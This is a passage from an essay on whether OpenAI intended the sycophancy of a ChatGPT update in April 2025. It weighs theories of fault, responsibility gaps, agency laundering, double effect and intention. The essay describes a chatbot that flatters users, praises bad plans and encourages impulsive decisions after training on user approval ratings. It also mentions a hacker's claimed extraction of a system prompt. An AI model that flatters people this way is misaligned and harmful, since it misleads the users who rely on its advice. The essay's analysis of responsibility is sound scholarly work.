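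Leah Libresco Sargeant, one of Alexander's readers, suggests asking whether a system would happily switch to doing the good without the bad if it could. However, this test cannot tell whether OpenAI used flattery as a means. A burglar who breaks a window to get in would happily have used an unlocked door, yet he broke the window on purpose. Similarly, an operator who would gladly do without a by-product does not have it as an end, but may still rely on it. Alexander also worries that people within an organization may answer the question differently from one another. At OpenAI, the staff responsible for the model's tone and those responsible for its growth might have disagreed about how many users they would give up for a less flattering model.

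Aashish Reddy, in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, defends the slogan for a limited class of cases. No reorganization would let the hospital cure every patient, because cancer is hard to cure. But other institutions produce bad results because of what they reward and punish, and would produce different results if they changed this. Reddy thinks it is reasonable to infer the purpose of these institutions from their results. He distinguishes purposes from goals, which he says exist in individuals' minds. Dan Davies, who draws on Beer, goes further in New Books Network's *Dan Davies, "The Unaccountability Machine"*, saying that a system "is not conscious and so does not have incentives" but responds to stimuli in consistent ways.

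Sycophancy meets Reddy's condition, because OpenAI greatly reduced it within months by changing what it rewarded. But a purpose in Reddy's sense is close to what this article calls selected behavior, and a system can have one whether or not anyone aimed at the result. Reddy allows that a system's purpose can match a person's goals when that person has enough control over it, as the head of a small company may. A critic who infers the aims of OpenAI's managers from ChatGPT's purpose would therefore have to show who controlled the rewards and what they were trying to do.

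### By-products that are known, profitable and kept

Alexander's objection defeats the slogan as a general rule, since every costly by-product would otherwise be a purpose. It does less damage to a narrower claim, that an operator has adopted a by-product as its own if the by-product meets three conditions:

- **Known:** the people in charge know that it occurs and what produces it.
- **Profitable:** they gain from the by-product itself, so that removing it and changing nothing else would cost them something they want.
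- **Kept:** they could remove it at a bearable cost, and they do not.

By the condition about profit, exhaust is not a purpose of New York's buses. The city gains nothing from the exhaust itself, since the buses would carry the same passengers without it. But if flattery is part of what brings people back to a chatbot, a company that removes it loses some of its users.

Knowing about a side effect and persisting anyway does not show that someone is acting for the sake of it unless they also gain from it. One of Alexander's readers repeats a joke about a man whose outdoor cats keep getting eaten by coyotes. Each time, he gets another cat from the shelter, until a neighbor remarks that he seems to be feeding shelter cats to coyotes. The remark fairly describes what he does and is a good reason to blame him, but nobody would conclude that he keeps cats for the coyotes' benefit, because he gains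 nothing when the cats are eaten.

An operator can meet all three conditions without having aimed at the by-product. A gym owner may know that many members stop coming, profit from their fees, and do nothing to bring them back. He has accepted their absence, but he might have built the same gym for members who came every day. If he sells ten times as many memberships as the building can serve, his plan depends on most members staying home, and it is much harder to call their absence a side effect. The equivalent at OpenAI would be a manager who set a target for daily users and counted on flattery to reach it. Neither the Times nor the Journal reports that anyone there reasoned this way. The narrower claim therefore supports a charge that the company accepted a by-product, and gives some evidence, but not proof, that the company wanted it.

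The model launched in April 2025 does not meet the third condition, because OpenAI withdrew it within days. The critics have a better case about the milder sycophancy of other versions. The March version that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, was one of those Altman had called too "sycophant-y". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to restore an earlier version because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. On this account, OpenAI knowingly kept some sycophancy, but did so to preserve abilities unrelated to flattery.

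OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o in August 2025 comes closer to meeting all three conditions, since the company knew from its own test that the model was more sycophantic than GPT-5. But some of the customers who asked for the model back may have wanted only its warmth, not its sycophancy. OpenAI also kept the kind of reward that the critics blame. In a December 2025 memo, Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", though the Journal reports that he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of that approach.

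OpenAI finally scheduled GPT-4o's retirement for 13 February 2026. Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people were still using it each day by then. OpenAI had little to lose by retiring a model with so few users, so the decision is weak evidence of what the company would do with a sycophantic model that still brought in many customers.

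## The case that blame does not depend on intent

OpenAI may be fully to blame for the flattery even if it is telling the truth when it calls the behavior unintended. To establish blame on this view, one has to show that the company could have foreseen the flattery and prevented it at a reasonable cost, whatever its managers privately hoped for. The dispute between OpenAI's defenders and many of its critics over what the company wanted then matters less.

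### Four degrees of fault

A driver who hits a cyclist because she wants to hurt him harms him purposely. If she only wants to get past him in a narrow street, but is sure she will hit him, she harms him knowingly. If she sees that it is dangerous to overtake on a blind bend and does it anyway to save a minute, she is reckless. If she is reading a message and never notices the bend, she is negligent. Courts use versions of these categories.

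Most people would blame her less at each step, but they would not excuse her in any of these cases. When she is reckless, she puts a minute of her own time ahead of someone else's safety. Carelessness is harder to explain as a fault, because it can seem unfair to blame her for not thinking of the danger. But she owed other people on the road her attention, and she chose to look at her phone instead.

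The political theorist Thompson (2017) reasons similarly about large organizations in *Designing Responsibility*. He accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. In his view, an executive who did not foresee a team's particular mistake is not excused if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, for example because her staff had strong incentives to finish quickly.

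A manager at OpenAI who approved the April update because flattery would bring people back would have acted purposely. One who approved it for other reasons, but was sure it would flatter people, would have acted knowingly. A reckless manager would have recognized a serious risk of sycophancy in this model and launched it without a good enough reason. A careless manager would have failed to ask a question that a careful person in her job would have asked. OpenAI comes close to conceding carelessness in its May postmortem, because it knew of the general risk but had not tested for it.

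Voinea, Register and colleagues argue in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026) that AI companies can be morally responsible for some harms from chatbots even if nobody at the company intended them and nobody could fully predict what the chatbot would write. They compare chatbots with novels and video games. A novelist can't change a book once readers have it, and she learns little about how they respond to it. The developers of an online game can watch for harmful patterns and release a patch. A chatbot company can monitor conversations in even finer detail and change the product at any time. It can therefore foresee general categories of harm, though not which user will suffer them, and can act when those harms appear.

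Voinea and colleagues also describe chatbots as built to flatter users, and count this among several deliberate design choices that encourage attachment. OpenAI denies that it made such a choice in April 2025. But Voinea and colleagues' points about foresight and control don't depend on the flattery being deliberate, and they are the ones that matter for a company that says it harmed people by accident.

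### The responsibility gap

The best-known challenge to this view is older than chatbots. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently.
2. A machine that learns changes the rules it acts on, so its makers and operators cannot predict or control what it will do in a given situation.
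3. Therefore there are things such a machine does for which nobody is responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will fall in the long run, but it could not have predicted or averted this particular failure. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer, and he doesn't think society can do without such machines.

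The argument seems to suit a chatbot, since nobody at OpenAI wrote the reply praising the idea of a soggy cereal cafe. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) applies it to language models used as advisers, and lists sycophancy among the technical features that create the responsibility gap. Developers can describe what a model tends to do, but can't easily explain why it produced a particular word. Responsibility is also spread across engineers, product designers, platform owners, regulators and users, and each can cite the system's complexity to reduce their own share.

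The April update differs from Matthias's elevator in two ways. First, OpenAI finished training the model before launch and could test it for as long as it liked. Many of the machines that worry Matthias keep learning while people use them, so their makers never have a finished product to test. Second, OpenAI withdrew the update because of a general tendency, which was that the model flattered people far too often. A statistical test can detect that. Matthias rejects statistical prediction of a learning machine's behavior because a good average is no guarantee against errors, which is a fair answer when the complaint is about one stranded executive.

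The main reply to Matthias is that the makers of a learning machine can be responsible for things other than its behavior. Matthias imagines a robot pet that discovers it can save battery power by galloping, and that runs into a small child. Rubel, Castro and Pham argue in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* that a manufacturer that sold the toy without fully testing whether it could knock over a toddler seems responsible for doing so, however unpredictable the galloping was. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a maker might have to answer for selling a learning elevator without properly advertising its dangers.

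OpenAI made the same kinds of decisions. Its staff chose to add a reward based on thumbs ratings, to launch without a test for sycophancy, and to launch on 24 April rather than a week later. They could have decided otherwise.

On this reply, developers aren't to blame for everything a model learns. Someone at OpenAI also decided to reward a playful style, and the model began to mention goblins, which hardly anyone could have foreseen. Developers can be at fault only for carelessness about what they controlled, and how much care they should have taken depends on what they could have expected.

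Gong (2025) tries to close the gap completely, proposing that where nobody seems responsible for a bad outcome, responsibility should go mainly to people who voluntarily did what made the situation uncontrolled and who expected to benefit personally. These conditions would probably apply to some of OpenAI's leaders. But they would also apply to a developer who ran every reasonable test and was unlucky, because neither condition concerns how careful anyone was. Gong's rule therefore seems better suited to deciding who should put things right than to deciding who behaved badly.

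Oimann and Tollon (2025) argue in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that the problem comes from how people think about responsibility, not from any advanced technology. The April case fits this view fairly well. The call center manager in the earlier example cannot predict which of his agents will hang up on which customer, but we can still ask, without any theory of machine learning, whether he should have expected some of them to hang up.

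### Many hands

If people made the relevant decisions, one can ask which people. Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. In government, he argued, so many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible.

OpenAI explained the April update this way, writing that each change had looked beneficial individually. The engineers who added the thumbs ratings could point out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Those who worked on memory could say that it makes ChatGPT more useful. The evaluators could say that they had run every test on the list, the testers could say that they had reported their unease, and the managers could say that the scores were good.

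In his later work, Thompson rejects several excuses, including "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If that excused one person, it would excuse each of the others too, and nobody would be responsible. He also recommends describing the outcome more specifically. It may be impossible to find one person who caused the environmental damage from an oil spill, but easier to find who failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, perhaps no individual made ChatGPT sycophantic, but some people decided what the launch tests would cover and left sycophancy out.

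Thompson admits that this approach has a limit, because the harm an organization does is often far greater than the sum of the faults one can find in its members. He therefore suggests asking who designed the faulty process, and who had the knowledge and power to change it but did not. He says an organization should also appoint specific people to oversee its procedures, so that everyone knows whom to blame if the same thing happens again. These overseers should know the organization well and be free from undue pressure.

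OpenAI promised some reforms of this kind. It said it would explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch, and would let problems with personality or reliability block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It did not say in the post who would give that approval, or whether that person would be independent of the teams responsible for growth. Still, the promise would make it easier to judge OpenAI if it launched another sycophantic model, because it could no longer say that its process did not include checking for sycophancy.

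### Agency laundering

A company can also make its part in a bad outcome harder to see. Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering, by analogy with money laundering, in which criminals mix illegal cash with a lawful business's takings. In their first example, which doesn't involve computers, the chair of a university department wants to abolish a subject. She has the power to do it herself but wants to avoid angering the people who teach it, so she gives the decision to a committee that she knows will abolish it. When colleagues complain, she tells them that the committee decided.

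Rubel and colleagues hold that someone launders their agency when all of the following are true:

1. They are morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. They ensure that another process, person or body has some causal role in it.
3. They attribute morally relevant qualities to what that process does, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. In this way they obscure how much they themselves contributed.
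5. As a result, they fail to account adequately for events for which they are responsible.

The last condition follows from their view that being responsible for something means being open to a demand for one's reasons and intentions. Laundering frustrates that demand. A chair who sets up a committee because she sincerely believes in departmental democracy has no reasons to hide, even if she can guess how the committee will vote.

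In 2017 reporters discovered that Facebook's automated system let advertisers target people who had described themselves as antisemites. Sheryl Sandberg, then the company's chief operating officer, replied that Facebook had "never intended or anticipated" this use. Rubel and colleagues accept that this was true but still conclude that Facebook laundered its agency. The automated system drew attention away from the company's decision to build it and to let it run with little supervision, which saved labor costs. They think the charge holds whether Facebook knew of the problem or was merely negligent.

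The case described in OpenAI's postmortems meets the first three conditions. The company is responsible for how ChatGPT behaves. It used reward signals to help shape the model and user ratings to help decide whether to launch it. It also wrote that it treats its offline evaluations as "a proxy for how useful our model is for our users", which attributes a morally relevant quality to those evaluations.

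The fourth condition is harder to establish. In the May post, OpenAI sometimes treats the changes as the cause, but it also admits that its decision to launch was wrong. It volunteered that it had overruled its own experts, which a company trying to use its metrics to avoid blame would hardly have done, so the charge of laundering fails for the decision to launch.

OpenAI explains its choice of rewards less fully. It says that thumbs ratings are often useful, but not what else the people who added them hoped to gain. It also writes that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly", which accepts a duty to read its data well. That duty is narrower than responsibility for choosing to reward approval, or for what the model did to the people who used it. These gaps in OpenAI's account amount to laundering only if the company uses an automated process to conceal its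 own role.

Rubel and colleagues warn that a company can launder its agency by claiming a responsibility gap. That risk would be greater if OpenAI later argued that sycophancy emerged from training and that nobody could have anticipated it. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether real gaps exist, so such a claim may sometimes be true. But a company that makes it should also explain what it did to find out how the system would behave.

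### Objections from both sides

Critics of OpenAI may think this position is too lenient on the company. Carelessness suggests someone forgot to check something, whereas OpenAI gained users from a model people liked. The law professor Bernstein, in *Why AI Companies Are Morally More Guilty Than Social Media?*, writes that social media companies were careless and became reckless, while the leaders of AI companies have been reckless from the start, because they had known the dangers for years. She thinks the difference helps predict behavior, since careless people may change what they do when they see evidence of harm.

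But the position doesn't require anyone to call the update careless. It sets a minimum level of blame, and evidence about what people knew can raise the charge to recklessness or worse. A profit motive is consistent with recklessness, because people often take reckless risks for money. Bernstein's evidence is also too general to settle this case. An executive may have worried for years about the dangers of AI without realizing that thumbs ratings would reward flattery in a particular update.

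Defenders object that almost every product does some foreseeable harm. Carmakers know that people will die in their cars, and knife makers know that cooks will cut themselves. If foreseeable harm were enough for blame, it would be wrong to sell nearly anything. Some people also doubt that chatbots cause the harms in question. Voinea and colleagues quote a description of this attitude, which sees attempts to blame AI companies as "a moral panic based on shaky evidence".

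Doubt about what caused an injury matters when someone blames OpenAI for that injury. It matters less to the charge of carelessness, because a driver who reads messages at the wheel is at fault even if she hits nobody. The point about cars and knives is correct, but it counts only against the view that a company is at fault for every harm it could foresee. A foreseeable harm gives a company a reason to weigh the risk and take reasonable precautions, and the company is at fault if it fails to do so or if the risk was not worth taking.

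### What would make the risk justified

Matthias describes a risk that was probably worth taking. Researchers built a system to recognize lung cancer cells, for use in places without an experienced pathologist. No test is perfect, so they favored the less dangerous error. They made the system very unlikely to miss a cancer but more likely to raise false alarms, which frighten healthy people and cost them money. Still, the benefit was large and there was no human expert to consult instead. Matthias thinks nobody could justly blame the programmer, provided people knew the system's limitations beforehand.

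The benefits of the April update were smaller. The improvements OpenAI promised may well have been real, but the company expected them to be subtle. People who needed them could have waited a little longer with the model they already had.

Precautions would have required little of OpenAI. Besides testing for sycophancy, it could have offered the update to volunteers first, as it later proposed to do in an "alpha" phase, or delayed the launch while it looked into the testers' unease. In the invented figures used earlier, testers felt uneasy about 325 updates, of which 40 had a serious flaw and 285 were sound. If a week's delay were enough to find the flaws, delaying all 325 would lose a week's benefit from the 285 sound updates and avoid 40 bad launches. The delays would be worthwhile if the harm from one bad launch were more than about seven times the benefit of one sound update over a week.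 That seems likely when the sound update is a subtle improvement and the flawed model might urge people to act on impulse, though nobody has measured the benefit or the harm.

A warning can make a risk more acceptable because people can then decide whether to take it. OpenAI gave no warning. It later admitted that its release notes contained too little information about the changes, and it has since promised to list known limitations. But a warning about flattery would probably protect people less than a warning about a sharp blade, because someone who is told that their plan is brilliant may not suspect that the warning applies.

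OpenAI's defenders have a stronger argument when they point to the speed of correction. A company that can withdraw a product within days, as OpenAI did, may reasonably take risks that a carmaker may not. This argument works well for faults that users notice and dislike, but less well for flattery, because many of the people it affects will enjoy it and give it a thumbs-up. A milder version might have lasted much longer. The rollback also could not undo decisions that people had already made on the model's advice.

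## Whether foreseeing an effect amounts to intending it

If a driver only wants to get past a cyclist but is sure she will hit him, she harms him knowingly. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether she also intends to harm him, and the argument over the April update depends on the same question. OpenAI's defenders and critics could agree about everything its staff knew and still disagree about whether they intended the flattery.

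A hypothetical case makes the accounts easier to compare. A firm chooses among versions of its chatbot by counting how many users come back each day. Its managers think people come back because the answers are useful. When they adopt this metric, they also expect the winning version to flatter users somewhat. They know the flattery is bad for users, don't want it, and aren't counting on it to raise the number.

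### Bentham and Sidgwick on unwanted results

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham drew the classic distinction between direct and oblique intention in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). A result is directly intentional if the prospect of producing it helped motivate the person to act. It is obliquely intentional if the person thought it likely but was not motivated by it.

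Bentham illustrates this with the death of King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot while they were hunting. If Tyrrel killed the king out of hatred, the death was directly intentional and his ultimate aim. If he killed the king to rob him, the death was still directly intentional, but only as a means. If he was aiming at a stag, saw that he was as likely to kill the king as the stag, and shot anyway, the death was obliquely intentional. If he never thought of the king, or believed there was no danger, it was unintentional.

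The managers in the invented firm are like the Tyrrel who shoots at the stag, so they intend the flattery obliquely. They would intend it directly, as a means, if they had adopted the metric because they expected flattery to bring people back.

In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick proposed to count as intended all the consequences of an act that the agent foresees "as certain or probable". He knew that people usually mean desired consequences when they speak of intention, but he recommended the wider sense for exact moral and legal discussion. He argued that we cannot escape responsibility for a bad result by pleading that we foresaw it but did not desire it. He kept the word "motive" for what the agent wants. On this view, a man who lies under oath to save his father has a good motive and a bad intention, and Sidgwick could say the same of the managers.

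One weakness of this proposal is that the reason for it concerns responsibility. If people can be responsible for harm they did not intend, as the careless driver is, then the managers can be held responsible without stretching "intention" to cover everything they foresaw. The wider sense would also apply to every company that releases a chatbot, since each knows that its chatbot will give some false answers and so, by Sidgwick's definition, intends them. "Intended" would then no longer distinguish a company that made its model lie from one that failed to make it perfectly accurate.

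### Anscombe on reasons for acting

In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, roughly the sense that asks for the agent's reason for acting. Someone who answers "I did not know I was doing that" denies that the question applies.

Anscombe's main example is a man who pumps poisoned water into a house. He moves his arm, which works the pump, which fills the tank, which poisons the people inside. If he does each of these things in order to do the next, the descriptions form a series, and the last one gives the intention of the whole. But if he knows about the poison and says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job, Anscombe holds that his answer gives no reason for poisoning anyone, so it doesn't mark the poisoning as intentional.

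One can question the managers in the same way. They compare versions of the chatbot to find the one people return to, and they want that one because they think it is the most useful. Making the chatbot flattering is not among these reasons. Anscombe also offers a test, which is that someone who does one thing so that another will happen cannot calmly accept that it won't. But if an engineer told the managers that the new metric wouldn't produce flattery after all, they would be pleased and carry on.

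Anscombe rejected Sidgwick's definition. She imagined a man who supports a child and must either do something disgraceful or go to prison, which would end his support. If he is equally responsible whether he abandons the child on purpose or merely foresees that prison will stop the payments, he must weigh the disgraceful act against abandoning the child, and he may well decide that the disgraceful act is the lesser evil. She thought that anyone who reasons this way will end up looking only at expected consequences and can talk himself into almost anything. Cremaschi, in *Anscombe on Consequentialism and Absolute Prohibitions*, answers that her picture of the tradition after Sidgwick shows a poor understanding of its history. Even so, her example makes it hard to believe that the distinction between intending and foreseeing an effect never matters.

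Anscombe saw that her account might seem to let people off too easily, since the man at the pump could claim to have had an innocent reason. Patheos' *Anscombe on War and Double Effect* quotes her attack on the idea that an intention is an inner act that a person can produce at will. If it were, she wrote, one could make any action lawful by "making a little speech to yourself" about what one means to be doing. A company's statement that it did not intend a result deserves the same suspicion if the company's conduct doesn't fit it.

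Anscombe also compares a man's shopping list with a list that a detective makes while following him around the shop. If the man has butter on his list but comes home with margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping. If he buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in the record. OpenAI's Model Spec resembles the shopping list, so the flattering model was a mistake in the shopping. People who infer a system's purpose from what it does are relying on the detective's list, which may be accurate but doesn't show what the man set out to buy. The comparison helps OpenAI only if its staff were actually following the Model Spec.

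### Double effect and the two bombers

Some moral philosophers think that a harm one intends is harder to justify than an equal harm one merely foresees. This is the idea behind the doctrine of double effect, which scholars trace to Thomas Aquinas's defense of killing in self-defense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives two traditional versions, which together come to this. A person may do something that has both a good and a bad effect if:

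1. the act itself is good or at least indifferent;
2. the person intends the good effect and not the bad one;
3. the bad effect is not the means to the good one;
4. the good effect is important enough to justify allowing the bad one.

Many people add that the person must try to keep the harm as small as possible, even at some cost to himself.

The usual illustration is a pair of bombers. Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces Michael Bratman's version from *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. Both men want to weaken the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, kill the children and so terrorize the enemy's population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that this will also destroy the school next door and kill the children. He has worried about this a great deal and decided that destroying the plant is worth it. Both men know that the same children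 will die, but the common view is that only Terror Bomber intends their deaths.

Two people can know the same things and cause the same deaths but differ in whether they intend those deaths. Bratman (1987) explains the difference by treating intentions as parts of plans. An earlier article, *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), describes the role an intention normally plays. Someone who intends a result looks for ways to bring it about and adjusts what he does to keep it on course. It would also be irrational for him to have other plans that conflict with it.

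If both bombers learn that the school will be closed on the day of the raid, Terror Bomber has to pick another day or target, while Strategic Bomber can go ahead. If each is also considering a second operation that would frighten local families into leaving before the raid, Terror Bomber has a reason to reject it, because it would ruin his plan, but Strategic Bomber has no such reason. Their feelings about the children don't explain this difference, since a Terror Bomber who regretted the deaths would still have to change his plan if the school were empty.

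Managers who intended their chatbot to flatter people would likewise have made plans to ensure that it did. If the winning version was blunt, they would have looked for ways to make it more flattering. They would have checked that it still flattered people after each round of changes, and turned down a project that threatened to remove the flattery. The managers in the invented firm do none of these things, so on this account they do not intend the flattery, even if they are certain it will occur.

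Judging intention by plans is useful in a real dispute because plans are more likely than private wishes to show up in documents and decisions. But evidence that a firm monitored an effect doesn't prove that it intended the effect. Bratman notes that a runner might check the wear on his sneakers to measure distance, without intending to wear them out. Similarly, a firm may measure flattery in order to reduce it, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-5.

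Under the doctrine of double effect, the managers are not excused merely because they do not intend the flattery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reading the doctrine that way. A doctor may sometimes give a dying patient pain relief that she believes will shorten his life, but she could not justify the same risk to treat kidney stones, although she would not intend the death in either case. The managers would still need a benefit large enough to justify the flattery, and they would have to try to reduce it. The third condition would also rule out the plan if the metric rose because of the flattery, which depends on how training works and how users behave.

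### When a side effect is too close to the means

Terror Bomber could argue that he intends the children only to seem dead, and that their actual deaths are a side effect. He needs the enemy to believe they are dead, but only until the war ends, and he would be delighted if they then turned out to be alive. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett made this argument famous. Almost everyone hears it as an evasion, but it is surprisingly hard to say what is wrong with it.

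The problem of closeness, as Delaney describes it in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, is that what first looks like an intended bad effect may turn out to be an intended neutral effect with a foreseen bad effect closely connected to it. If people may describe their means as narrowly as they like, hardly anyone will count as intending harm.

Suppose a manager instructs a chatbot to praise every business plan that users show it. When people complain, he says that he wanted praise and never wanted to mislead anyone. But some business plans are bad, so praising every plan includes praising the bad ones, and no further event separates what he ordered from the misleading praise he disowns.

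A metric leads to flattery less directly than an instruction of this kind does. When a firm rewards thumbs-up ratings, the outcome also depends on what users happen to like, what else the firm rewards and what the model learns, so training could still produce an honest model. The line about matching the user's vibe, which a hacker claimed to have found in OpenAI's system prompt, falls somewhere between the two. A critic who says that choosing the metric was the same as choosing flattery is treating the metric as if it were an instruction to flatter.

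Chappell, in *What have I done?*, rejects foresight, probability and closeness as tests of whether an effect is intended, and relies instead on our shared understanding of what counts as doing a given thing. Most people would say that a manager who orders a chatbot to praise every plan is making it flatter users. Fewer would say this of a manager who uses return visits as the metric, at least until he learns that the metric rewards flattery. Chappell's approach fits these examples well, but it helps little where people lack a settled understanding, and they have had only a few years to form one about training chatbots.

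According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Warren Quinn revised the doctrine to focus on cases in which someone deliberately involves people in something to further his purpose through their involvement, and they are harmed at least partly as a result. The harm itself need not be useful to him. Quinn thought that harm of this kind needs a larger benefit to justify it than harm that is a by-product.

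Quinn's version helps with cases where the managers intend the flattery but not the harm it leads to. Suppose they rely on flattery to bring people back, and one user, encouraged by the chatbot, quits his job to open a hopeless cafe. The managers wanted him flattered but had no use for his ruin, so a strict test would treat the ruin as a side effect. On Quinn's view, they must answer for it more strictly than that, because they used him for their own purpose and he was harmed by it. But the idea is very broad. It would seem to apply also to a restaurant owner when a customer chokes, since she profits from her customers' eating.

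### Knobe's chairman

Most people who argue about ChatGPT have never heard of oblique intention, so it helps to know how they ordinarily use the word "intentionally". The philosopher Joshua Knobe tested this in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003). He approached 78 people in a Manhattan park and randomly gave each of them one of two versions of a story about a company.

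In the harm version, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board about a new program that will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies, "I don't care at all about harming the environment." He says he just wants to make as much profit as he can, and tells the vice-president to start the program. They start it, and it harms the environment. The help version is identical, except that the program helps the environment.

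Of those who read the harm version, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read the help version said he had helped it intentionally. If the two groups were equal in size, that is about 32 of 39 people against 9 of 39, a difference that would very rarely arise by chance.

Knobe then tested the idea on 42 other people with a military story. A lieutenant orders a squad to the top of a hill, caring only about taking the hill. In one version the move exposes the soldiers to enemy fire, and in the other it takes them out of danger. Of the people given the first version, 77% said the lieutenant had intentionally put the soldiers in danger, while 30% of those given the second said he had intentionally taken them out of danger.

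Knobe also asked participants how much blame or praise the man deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6. The average was 4.8 for blame but only 1.4 for praise, and people who gave more blame or praise were also more likely to say that the effect was intentional. Knobe suggested that blame might explain the difference, because people are quick to blame someone for a bad side effect and slow to praise him for a good one, and this affects whether they say he brought it about intentionally.

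The result has held up well. *The Knobe Effect*, a later review, lists replications with many other stories, in another culture and with children. It also divides explanations of the result into those that appeal to people's ordinary concept of intentional action and those that don't.

If the result comes from the concept, people are using the word correctly, and the meaning of "intentionally" is partly moral. If it does not, people may share a neutral concept but misapply it because they are angry with the chairman and choose a word that condemns him. Or they may be thinking about what their answer would suggest to a listener. Saying that he did not harm the environment intentionally sounds like excusing him, which they don't want to do. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman defended an explanation of this last kind. In his 2004 reply, Knobe pointed out that they accepted his findings about how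 people use the word but questioned what those findings show about the concept.

The legal philosopher Antony Duff had published a theory more than a decade earlier that fits the results without treating them as a mistake. In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, he argues that to call an act intentional is to hold the person answerable for it. We hold people answerable for results they acted to bring about, and for results they expected and had a reason to avoid. His example is a man who crosses a snowy lawn, knowing he will leave tracks. It would normally be odd to say that he marked the snow intentionally, but not if someone had asked for it to be left untouched, because he could then fairly be asked why he marked it. In Knobe's story, the chairman owes an explanation for going ahead when the program harms the environment, because the harm is a reason against it. He owes no such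 explanation when the program helps the environment.

On any of these explanations, how people talk is weak evidence about a company's aims. Someone who thinks sycophancy is harmful will tend to say that OpenAI produced it intentionally, but would probably not say so of an equally foreseen benefit. If the April update had made ChatGPT a little more honest as a by-product of a commercial change, few critics would have said that OpenAI made it more honest intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar worry about double effect. If people decide that a harm was intended partly because they disapprove of it, they cannot use the intention to justify their disapproval.

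The experiment also differs from the OpenAI case in ways that make the chairman look worse. His vice-president tells him the program will do harm, and he says he doesn't care. OpenAI had published a rule against sycophancy, and it says nobody told the people who approved the launch that this model was sycophantic. Knobe also wrote that ordinary language is not "a court of final appeal" on what is truly intentional.

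### Doing something intentionally without intending it

Knobe asked whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, not whether he intended to harm it. People can reasonably give different answers to these similar-sounding questions.

Bratman imagines running a marathon in sneakers that are a family heirloom, and noticing as he runs that he is wearing them out. He wears them out intentionally, since he knows it is happening, it matters to him, and he keeps running. But he does not intend to wear them out. He isn't looking for ways to do it, and if they survived the race he would have lost nothing. Bratman thinks we describe what people intend to explain and predict what they do next, whereas we classify their actions as intentional partly to hold them responsible.

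Duff reaches a similar conclusion by asking whether the action would have failed if the effect had not occurred. He considers a man who is desperate to leave London and boards the first available plane, knowing that it is going to Manchester, a place he dislikes. If the plane landed in Luton instead, his plan would still have succeeded. He therefore does not intend to go to Manchester, although he travels there intentionally. Duff says the man intends to board the plane despite where it is going.

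The test also gives the right answer about the burglar who would have preferred an unlocked door. If his brick bounces off the window, his attempt has failed at that point, so breaking the window was part of what he intended.

The managers in the invented firm likewise adopt the metric despite the flattery they expect. Their action would not fail if the flattery never appeared, so they do not intend it, but they know it is a reason against adopting the metric. If they are sure the flattery will come, it is fair to say that they flatter their users intentionally. A spokesman who then said the flattery was "not intended" would be telling the truth, but most listeners would take him to mean that the firm did not flatter its users intentionally.

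### How likely the flattery has to be

The accounts also differ over how much the managers' confidence matters. The managers might be certain that the metric will produce some flattery, or think this probable (say, a 70% chance) or merely possible (say, a 5% chance). In each case, they neither want the flattery nor rely on it.

| Account | Certain | Probable | Merely possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentham | Obliquely intentional | Obliquely intentional | Probably unintentional |
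| Sidgwick | Intended | Intended | Not intended |
| Anscombe | Not intended | Not intended | Not intended |
| Double effect | Not intended, but hard to justify | Not intended, but needs justifying | Not intended, and easier to justify |
| Bratman | Not intended, but perhaps done intentionally | Not intended | Not intended |
| People in Knobe's experiment | Most would probably call it intentional | He did not test this | He did not test this |

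It is unclear whether Bentham would count a result with a 5% chance as intended. His definition requires a result to appear "likely", while in his example of an unintentional killing Tyrrel saw no danger at all, and a small but real danger falls between the two. Sidgwick's view has a different problem, because it makes a result intended as soon as it passes from possible to probable. If the managers' estimate rose from 45% to 55% overnight, they would have a new intention even though their plans and wishes had not changed.

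For Anscombe and Bratman, how likely an effect is does not determine whether it is an aim or a side effect. A manager who tries to make a chatbot more flattering because he hopes it will bring users back is aiming at flattery, even if he thinks the attempt has only a 5% chance of working.

None of these accounts treats a result as intended merely because it was foreseeable. Sidgwick, whose account is the broadest, includes only what the agent actually foresaw. Tyrrel does not intend the king's death if the possibility never occurs to him, and the man at the pump can reject Anscombe's question if he doesn't know about the poison. Even Knobe's chairman has been told what the program will do. So if OpenAI's staff could have expected the April model to flatter people but did not, they did not intend the flattery in any of these senses.

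### Whose intention counts

The invented managers all think alike, which real managers seldom do. One real manager might have approved the metric because she thought it measured usefulness, another because he expected flattery to bring people back, and a third because she trusted the other two. It is unclear which manager's intention would then count as the firm's.

One view is that only people have intentions, and that a company's intention is shorthand for what the people in charge intended. But Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organized group can have its own beliefs and aims, which can't always be determined by counting how many members share them.

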